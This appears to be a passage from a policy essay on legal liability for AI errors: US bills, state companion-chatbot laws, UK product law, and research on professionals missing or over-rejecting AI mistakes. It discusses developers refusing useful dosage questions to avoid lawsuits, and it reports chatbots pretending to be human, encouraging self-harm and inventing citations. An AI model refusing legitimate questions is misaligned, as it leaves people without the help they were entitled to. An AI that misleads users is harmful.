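In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared the bill to the law that lets parents sue the maker of a defective toy car. The sponsors' summary, the committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop AI. Companies can therefore look for the cheapest effective safeguard, but they may not learn whether it was good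 enough until someone sues.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (Reason, 2025) predicted that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The National Law Review objected more narrowly that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. This is a serious problem for the duty-of-care argument because a new rule cannot make a company test a product it has already released.

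PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a different duty of care, which would have required developers to design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). A single wrong dose would hardly count as a catastrophic risk. Under the version Reuters described in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett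 and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Companion-chatbot laws

American states have moved faster, mostly to protect children who use companion chatbots, which hold continuing, humanlike conversations. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025), which the governor approved on 13 October, requires operators to warn that these chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for damages and for an order to stop it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300*.

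Specific rules like these make a claim easier to prove. A family does not need an expert on reasonable testing to show that an operator had no warning in place. But an operator can follow every rule and still be careless about a danger the law does not mention.

California legislators removed independent audits from SB 243 before passing it, according to the Legislature's analysis of the final bill. In September 2026, the state brought audits back in a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes this law and a stricter one that New York's governor signed on 28 October. From 1 January 2027, New York will ban a dozen types of unsafe feature in companion chatbots' interactions with people under 18. The state attorney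 general will be able to seek damages or have the chatbot shut down. The banned features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found common rules on telling users they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and not misrepresenting a chatbot as a licensed professional, but large differences in which products the laws cover. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted.

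In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork of laws that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls would help least when parents do not know which chatbot their child uses, a problem that Americans for Responsible Innovation also raises.

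These laws would rarely help an adult who got wrong dosage advice from a general assistant, because most of their duties concern minors, crises or deception about what the chatbot is.

### The Law Commission's review

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented a European directive that the EU is now replacing. The UK no longer has to adopt the EU's changes, so a patient in Dublin may soon have a strict liability claim that a patient in London lacks. The UKJT thinks the Act probably excludes software sold without a physical product. The Law Commission's planned review of the Act will cover software.

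Adding software to the Act's definition of a product would remove the first obstacle. But the London patient would still have to prove the defect without the EU's presumptions, and the developer could still argue that the answer was information. To help people who rely on AI advice, the Commission's recommendations would need to address both problems, and Parliament would then have to enact them.

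### Unforeseeable uses and refused advice

Developers of general-purpose models object that they cannot predict everything people will do with them. A toymaker can list most of the ways a child might play with a toy car, but people use the same chatbot to plan meals, write software and choose medicines. This objection is a good reason to limit the duty to foreseeable uses, as advocates already propose. It does not excuse the methotrexate error, because questions about medication are among the most predictable a popular chatbot will receive.

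The number of possible errors is a harder problem. A developer may foresee that its model will get some doses wrong without knowing which drug, patient or wording will lead to the error. Under a duty of care, a court could ask whether the developer tested common and dangerous drugs thoroughly and had a sensible method for the rest. Strict liability could make the developer pay even if it had done both.

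Liability might also make developers refuse questions they could usefully answer. If 100,000 people ask about methotrexate and 20 receive a dangerous answer, the developer may have to compensate those 20, but it collects nothing extra from the people whom correct answers saved from mistakes. It may therefore be cheaper for the developer to refuse every question about doses, even if the answers prevent more injuries than they cause.

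A developer could design the assistant to do something between guessing and refusing, such as quoting the official leaflet, asking what the label says and giving the number of an urgent advice line. A court applying a duty of care can weigh the benefits of answering against the risks, which makes the duty less likely than strict liability to discourage good advice. But no legal standard removes this problem completely, because companies can expect lawsuits over harmful answers much more often than over unhelpful refusals.

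### Open-weight models

The developer of an *open-weight model* lets others download its trained parameters and run it themselves. The developer cannot then see their conversations or correct their copies. The developer's duty after release would be little more than to investigate reports, publish warnings and offer a better version. There is a case for more testing before release, since the developer cannot recall a dangerous copy.

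The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial medical assistant, it is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model. This is sensible where the company can test the finished product. But a patient who runs a free model at home may have nobody to claim compensation from.

The AI LEAD Act would protect the original developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. That is fair if a user removed the model's safeguards. If the original model already confused daily and weekly doses, the modification was not the sole cause, and the developer should remain liable.

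### Free speech

In the United States, developers may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. An appeals court considered a similar question in 1991, after two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products and which it compared to a compass.

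An AI-generated dose is more like the chart because the patient uses it directly as technical guidance, while an answer about politics is more like the book. A law requiring developers to test medical answers would therefore be easier to defend than one restricting what a chatbot could say about controversial subjects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined industry groups in opposing SB 243, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*.

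Developers have also relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected that defence for chatbots. The AI LEAD Act's findings state that it would not implicate expressive speech, but a declaration by Congress cannot settle that constitutional question.

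### When the developer cannot pay

Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that faced several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence. If a developer owes injured people $50 million but has only $5 million, those people will recover on average at most a tenth of their losses unless someone else pays.

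Liability also deters a developer less when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites the economic finding that those assets set the practical limit on the company's liability. A developer with $5 million loses no more from a $500 million disaster than from a $5 million one. Insurance could raise that limit, but Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

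The EU directive lets injured people claim from other companies in some cases, such as the maker of a defective component or the importer of a product from outside the EU. Member states may also set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover from anyone liable. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could be held liable in place of an insolvent developer. That would help the patient, but a family doctor could have to pay damages for the developer's fault.

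Compulsory insurance for developers would be fairer to the doctor, if insurers would sell it. Legislators could also require independent audits, as California now does to check whether chatbot developers comply with its law on risks to children. An audit can prevent an injury even if the company later has no money to compensate anyone.

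## Whether trained professionals catch AI errors

The user-responsibility rule rests on the assumption that a trained person will usually notice when an AI system is wrong. In one of the clearest tests of this assumption, a team in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to examine 200 knee MRI scans and judge whether the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, had ruptured. Each clinician read all the scans twice, with a two-week break between readings, once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and once without. This *crossover* design compares clinicians with themselves, so differences in skill between people don't distort the result.

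The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 AI-assisted readings. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

That percentage is high because the AI removed so many of the clinicians' ordinary mistakes that the ones it introduced made up a large share of those left. The AI misled clinicians in only 1.7% of all readings and corrected them in 10.4%.

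The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and none thought the AI had misled them. A hospital therefore can't find out how often this happens by asking its staff.

### Why average accuracy can hide weaker checking

The table below scales the study's results to 1,000 readings and separates the scans that the AI got right from those it got wrong.

| | Readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
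|---|---|---|---|
| **AI correct** | 909 | 802 (88%) | 903 (99%) |
| **AI wrong** | 91 | 70 (77%) | 61 (67%) |
| **All readings** | 1,000 | 872 (87%) | 964 (96%) |

The clinicians gave 101 more correct answers on readings the AI got right and nine fewer on readings it got wrong. Their average rose because the AI was right ten times as often as it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that its clinicians had become worse at the readings the AI got wrong, where they were the only safeguard.

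The table also partly supports the rule. The AI alone would have made 91 mistakes, and the clinicians using it made 36, so their review was useful. But they missed a third of the AI's errors, even though they see knee injuries in their daily work, knew that the system made mistakes and had the scan in front of them.

The AI may not have caused all of the 132 misled answers, because people sometimes change their minds when they read a difficult scan a second time. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong.

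### Planting errors on purpose

In the knee study, the AI made its own mistakes. Many researchers plant errors instead, because a good system may err too rarely to provide enough cases. A full experiment of this kind gives some people correct advice, some wrong advice and some no advice. Comparing the first two groups with the third shows how much correct advice improves performance and how much wrong advice worsens it.

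*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors could ignore the advice or use other resources, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

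Doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That figure is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

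The result is bad news for regulators who expect training to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that training was useless, because the trial had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI advice, so we don't know how these doctors would have scored unaided. If they would have scored 73%, the errors only removed the benefit of the AI, but if they would have scored 80%, the errors left them worse off than with no AI.

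*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy below what they achieved without AI.

The most alarming figures come from a 2023 experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays), in which a computer was set to suggest the wrong category on a standard scale of suspicion for some of the images. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. In the knee study, clinicians were still right about 67% of the time when the AI was wrong. The rate at which professionals catch errors evidently varies, so a regulator can't assume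 that a figure from one task applies to another.

### Which kind of expertise helps

Experience usually protects people from being misled by AI, but in the knee study, training in the particular task seems to have mattered more than years in the profession. The AI misled the nine sports medicine specialists an average of 1.6 times each, the 16 trainees in that field 3.1 times, and the 15 orthopaedic clinicians without sports medicine training 4.5 times. Yet the third group had spent five to ten years in general orthopaedics, far longer than the trainees had spent in practice.

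This supports the worry about professionals who use AI outside their specialism. But the less specialised clinicians also benefited the most, improving from 79.0% to 95.5%. Employers therefore have the strongest reason to give the tool to the people least able to catch its errors.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper divide in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. The residents had to choose between annual screening, a follow-up scan, more imaging and a biopsy.

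Residents early in their training chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The advanced residents may still have been susceptible to AI errors. There were only ten of them, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. An estimate of 20% for an obvious cancer is a large error. A doctor might not question an estimate that was wrong by ten points, even if that was enough to change the treatment.

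*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar result from a small study in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

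### Citations, explanations and warnings

Regulators often tell professionals to check an AI output against its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answer and the textbook passages, guidelines or case reports it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the tool's answer and could then change their own.

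Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which is a good exchange overall. But the sources had a large effect on whether they resisted the tool's errors. In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and the tool gave a wrong one:

- **No source seemed to support the tool:** physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%).
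- **At least one source seemed to support it:** they kept their right answer in 8 of 23 (34.8%).

These physicians were misled despite taking care to read and judge the sources. Relying on the sources was usually sensible, since the tool was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others. A tribunal that asked only whether the physicians had checked the citations would find that they had.

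The groups are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random. The wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible in other ways, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch AI errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and a visual display of what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect. It also cites research in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation helps someone catch an error only if it reveals a flaw they can recognise. For example, a model can generate the false claim that patients take methotrexate daily, along with a fluent account of how steady drug levels reduce inflammation.

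Warnings seem no more reliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. The Beijing team displayed the AI's confidence beside each diagnosis and told clinicians beforehand to be careful when it was low. The clinicians still made more mistakes on the low-confidence cases. These scans were probably harder, but the clinicians did worse on some of them with the AI's help than they had alone.

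### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A professional who forms a view before reading the AI's output can compare the two, like the auditor who draws up a separate list of risks.

The physicians in the dermatology study committed to an answer first, and when the tool was wrong they still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers. This precaution is therefore not enough, although they might have done worse without it. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with ordinary resources.

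*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. Others trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

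Recording the first view also lets the hospital count how often doctors abandon a right answer, which it could not learn from the final record alone. But as with the auditor's board minutes, this approach saves little time.

Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that automation bias is most dangerous when people are rushed, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. This is plausible, but Gitau offers no experiment to support it, and neither the knee study nor the trial in Pakistan varied the time available.

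The knee study provides some indirect evidence. Clinicians without sports medicine training spent 16.1 seconds on each scan when working alone and 8.9 seconds with the AI, while the specialists spent between eight and nine seconds either way. The people who sped up the most were also misled most often, but this may only mean that they found the scans harder and had more to gain from help.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

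A system could also withhold its diagnosis when it is likely to mislead. The Beijing team estimated the effect of withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans. Misled answers would have fallen from 132 to 77, and corrected ones only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would have fallen by less than a tenth, from 290 to 265. The team did not test this with clinicians, but used their answers from the round without AI and assumed they would answer the same way again.

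*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an AI's uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present.

Whether withholding predictions helps also depends on whether the human or the model is more accurate. In the simulations in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding improved results when the human was more accurate, but showing every prediction worked better when the model was. A hospital would therefore need to measure the accuracy of both its doctors and its tool before choosing, and again after each update to the tool.

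There is less evidence of this kind than advice. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies such as training, explanations and human oversight without bringing together the evidence on whether they work.

### Lawyers, auditors and programmers

Legal regulators have written some of the strictest rules on checking AI outputs, but there is little evidence on how well lawyers check them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys research on legal AI. The studies it covers measured how often models invent material, how often commercial research tools make errors, whether law professors prefer AI answers to those of other professors, and how well AI checks citations. None tested how many planted errors lawyers find. There seems to be no comparable experiment on auditors either.

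Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. This total can't be used to calculate how often lawyers miss fabricated citations, because it includes filings by people without a lawyer and nobody counts the fabricated citations that lawyers remove before filing.

The errors that reach the news, such as non-existent cases, are the easiest to catch. Someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument. Automated checkers have similar difficulty. *From Process to Evidence* reports that checkers reliably found non-existent cases but not wrong page references or misstatements of what a case had decided. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and found that GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them, but its overall score implies that more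 than half of its warnings were false alarms.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 programmers reviewed a change to a program and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Some saw simple code and others complex code, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label made no statistically detectable difference.

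The result suggests that part of the problem is that people approve work they can't easily check, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It also gives reason to doubt that labelling a document as AI-generated will by itself make people review it more carefully.

Programmers describe themselves as more cautious than this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 64.9% of 239 surveyed practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones. 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained at the end of a review, compared with 19.4% for a human one. But they may act differently when they are busy. Developers in another survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), described problems with AI-written code that led them to review it less deeply or to concentrate on broad concerns. About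 27% said they encountered subtly incorrect code at least half the time. One participant described a change that appeared to fix a problem but had a fault, which the team found only after adding the change to the product.

Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 47 people wrote security-related code. Those with an AI assistant produced less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. A programmer who mistakenly believes their code is secure has no reason to ask for a second review.

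### When professionals reject correct advice

People can also trust an AI system too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors diagnosing written cases using ordinary resources, with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

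The comparison with GPT-4 alone was not the main test the trial was designed for, and written cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Even so, doctors would have scored much higher by copying the model's answers than by using their judgement. A later trial of treatment decisions, reported in *AI Consilium*, was more encouraging. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer.

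A recent trial of lung pathology may show the same problem with a much more accurate model. Pathologists examined tissue samples with and without an AI system, and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 assisted readings. In 4,327 of them the pathologist confirmed a correct diagnosis, and in another 477 the pathologist changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so in at least 340 of the remaining 460, the AI displayed the right answer and the pathologist still gave a wrong one.

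In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a group of physicians trusted 67 wrong outputs from a reasoning model and distrusted 37 correct ones. They made fewer such mistakes with an agentic system, which showed how it had used its tools to reach an answer.

Medical Economics describes a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. It also notes that people often override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this the most. The experience that helps specialists catch an AI's errors may therefore also lead them to reject its good advice.

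This complicates the case for holding professionals responsible. If a regulator considers only the harm from wrong outputs that doctors accepted, it will encourage doctors to override the AI more often. When the AI is usually right, those extra overrides could harm more patients than they protect. Experiments that vary how accountable people are for their decisions test this more directly.

### Tasks where people and AI work well together

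The best results come from narrow tasks in which the professional can see the evidence. In the largest trial, MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening by radiologists with AI support. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

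The researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which are found between one screening and the next, to check whether the radiologists were missing more cancers despite the higher detection rate. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so AI support was at least no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is good evidence that a well-designed combination of people and AI can outperform two people. It is weaker evidence that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because the trial measured how the whole arrangement performed. The screening programme decided how the radiologists would use the AI and followed the women afterwards, neither of which an individual radiologist could have done.

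AI has produced similar gains in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. When the AI marks a spot on the screen, the doctor can look at it and decide whether it is an adenoma, so false alarms are easy to dismiss. A growth that the AI fails to mark is harder to catch, because nothing prompts the doctor to look again.

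With a risk score, professionals have nothing comparable to look at. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, already in use with patients, that independent researchers tested on hospital data. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would have ranked the first as riskier only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As in the earlier sepsis example, routine use had not revealed the fault.

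### Loss of skill

Checking an AI system requires skills that people may lose by using it. A 2025 study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after AI became routine in their work. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the decline was real, these doctors had become about a fifth less able to find adenomas unaided.

Sánchez reasonably classifies this as an early signal rather than an established effect. The study compared two periods, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. It also does not show whether the doctors would recover the skill with practice.

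The loss of skill would do little harm while the AI was working well, since doctors find more adenomas with it than without. It would matter when the system was unavailable or missed something, which is when the user-responsibility rule relies on the doctor. Gitau expects the same of pathologists, who may get worse at recognizing unusual cells as AI takes over the routine ones.

On their own, doctors can't easily keep their skills from fading if their hospital has made AI part of every procedure. The hospital could schedule some sessions without AI and track how well its doctors perform in them. If it does neither, it is hard to see why a doctor should bear all the blame for the lost skill.

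### How far the findings apply to newer models

The language models in these trials included GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 and Llama 4, and developers have since released much more accurate ones. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues also tested their tool without physicians, on questions drawn from case reports published after the models were trained. When the tool found enough source material, it answered 62.2% correctly with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5, which is itself more than a year old. The physicians used a Llama 4 version, so they saw more wrong answers than they would today.

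Progress has been less steady in law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Where models have improved, professionals will probably encounter errors less often than participants did in the experiments. Half of the cases in the Pakistan trial included bad advice, and half of the estimates shown to the radiology residents were wrong. The lung pathology model, by comparison, was wrong in 2.3% of readings.

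Gaube and colleagues write that the rate at which people catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer is. Better models do not make doctors more capable, and they may make the remaining errors harder to detect, because a model that no longer gives absurd answers will still give some plausible wrong ones. If doctors also watch a reliable system less closely, they could catch a smaller share of its errors.

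Suppose an old model gets 100 of 1,000 doses wrong and doctors catch 60 of the errors, so 40 wrong doses reach patients. A new model gets 10 of 1,000 wrong, and doctors who have learned to trust it catch only 2, so 8 reach patients. The new model is clearly safer, and a hospital would be wrong to go back to the old one. But the doctors now catch one error in five instead of three in five, and under the user-responsibility rule they are responsible for all 8 they miss.

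## Whether being held responsible makes people check

Trained professionals miss some AI errors that they could have caught. A defender of the user-responsibility rule can reply that people will look harder if mistakes have worse consequences for them. Whether they do depends partly on whether a check is likely enough to find an error to justify the time it takes.

### What a check is worth to the user

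A user who considers only their own costs will check an output when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the user's loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss the user can expect to avoid by checking.

Suppose an accountant uses AI for two jobs. One tool copies figures from a client's receipts into a tax return, and the accountant can compare the return with the receipts. The other gives each client a fraud-risk score, and the accountant can do little more than judge whether the score looks plausible. In both jobs, one output in 20 is wrong (p = 0.05). Each uncaught error costs the accountant £20,000, and each check takes time worth £50.

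Comparing the return with the receipts catches 60% of errors, so the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × £20,000 = £600. Looking at the score catches only 2%, so that check is worth £20 and the accountant skips it. If a regulator raised the penalty to £100,000, looking at the score would be worth £100 and the accountant would do it, but 98% of the wrong scores would still get through.

| | Value of a check | Does the accountant check? | Errors that get through in 1,000 uses |
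|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax return, £20,000 penalty** | £600 | Yes | 20 of 50 |
| **Risk score, £20,000 penalty** | £20 | No | 50 of 50 |
| **Risk score, £100,000 penalty** | £100 | Yes | 49 of 50 |

The larger penalty makes the accountant spend £50,000 checking 1,000 scores to catch one error. If each error does £20,000 of harm to a client, the checks cost more than twice as much as the harm they prevent.

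The formula slightly understates the case for the rule because it treats d as fixed. Someone who fears a large penalty may also check more carefully. That would help with the receipts but not much with the score, because the accountant has nothing to compare the score with.

Users also act on what they believe about p, which may be wrong. An accountant who thinks that only one tax return in 1,000 contains an error will value the check at £12 and skip it, although it is worth £600. Such underestimates may be common, since none of the clinicians interviewed after the Beijing knee study thought the AI had misled them. If the tool really does improve, so that fewer than about one return in 240 contains an error, checking is also no longer worth the money.

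Insurance reduces L, the accountant's loss. If an insurer covers 95% of the £20,000, the accountant loses only £1,000, and checking the tax return is worth £30, which is less than it costs. Higher premiums after a claim would restore some of the incentive to check.

### Less use, more paperwork and compensation

A penalty can also make people stop using a tool. With a £20,000 penalty, each unchecked risk score costs the accountant £1,000 on average. With a £100,000 penalty, each checked score costs an average of £4,950 (£50 for the check and £4,900 in penalties for errors the check misses). The accountant will give up the tool unless it saves at least that much per score.

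Holding users responsible can be useful even when they can't check a tool's outputs, because it can lead them to stop using a harmful tool. If the penalty equals the harm, an accountant who receives all the benefit of a tool will stop using it when it does more harm than good. If the penalty is five times the harm, the accountant will also give up some tools worth using. When doctors use AI, most of the benefit goes to their patients, so a penalty for accepting wrong advice can lead doctors to override the AI too often. An employee may not be free to stop using the tool.

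Paperwork can be a better investment for the user than checking. If a £30 record of the accountant's reasoning halves the chance that a regulator will blame them, it is worth £500 to them, even though it catches no errors. Written records have some use, since a firm can search them for patterns. But if a regulator rewards complete files, users may complete their files without reducing the number of errors.

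Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court made the lawyer pay $2,500 himself but did not punish the firm, which had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. A policy and training are reasonable precautions, but here they did not prevent the error or ensure that he corrected it properly.

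Compensation is the strongest remaining reason to make the user pay. Fifty errors in 1,000 unchecked risk scores would cost clients £1 million. If the accountant's firm pays that sum, the clients are no worse off, even if the accountant's behaviour has not changed. A fine paid to a court or regulator would not compensate them.

### When the developer can fix the error more cheaply

The developer of the fraud tool might spend £500,000 to reduce the share of wrong scores from 5% to 3%. Over a million uses, the fix costs 50p and prevents £400 of harm per use. The accountant's check costs £50 and prevents £20 of harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in the developer's position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that the law should often make that party bear the cost of accidents.

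The result depends on how often people use the tool. If they use it only 1,000 times, the same fix costs £500 per use, which is more than the harm it prevents. The user's check can also still be worthwhile after a good fix. If a similar fix reduced errors in tax returns from 5% to 3%, comparing each return with the receipts would still be worth £360 to the accountant.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose fixes of this kind for legal research. Developers could build citation checks into free chatbots, have weak models decline legal work, or switch automatically to a stronger model. The proposals don't include cost estimates. A stronger model makes every answer cost more, but when every user needs the check, the added cost would have to be very high to exceed the value of the time users would spend checking for themselves.

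### Experiments on accountability

People do not always weigh costs and benefits as the formula assumes. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task, following a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to events. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

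In six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. The researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. So they expected errors and could check for them at a glance, but they often failed to act on what the gauges showed. Their mistakes had no consequences for them, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether holding them responsible would have helped.

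In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites this study and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability improves performance, but also notes that little research on accountability deals with automated systems.

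Professional pilots had responded differently in 1998, when Mosier, Skitka and Heers put them through simulated flights that gave them chances to make errors of omission and commission. Holding some of them accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports an earlier series of studies that also focused on people who saw themselves as accountable. But careful people may both check more and feel more accountable, so these results do not show that the feeling caused the checking.

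The difference may be because pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's demand added little. If so, reminding doctors and solicitors that they are responsible may not change much either. But the study does not show that a severe penalty would fail, because an experimenter cannot take away a pilot's licence.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected indications that had not been there. A professional may therefore sincerely report a check that never happened, which is another reason for regulators to be wary of paperwork.

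### When a firm promises to pay

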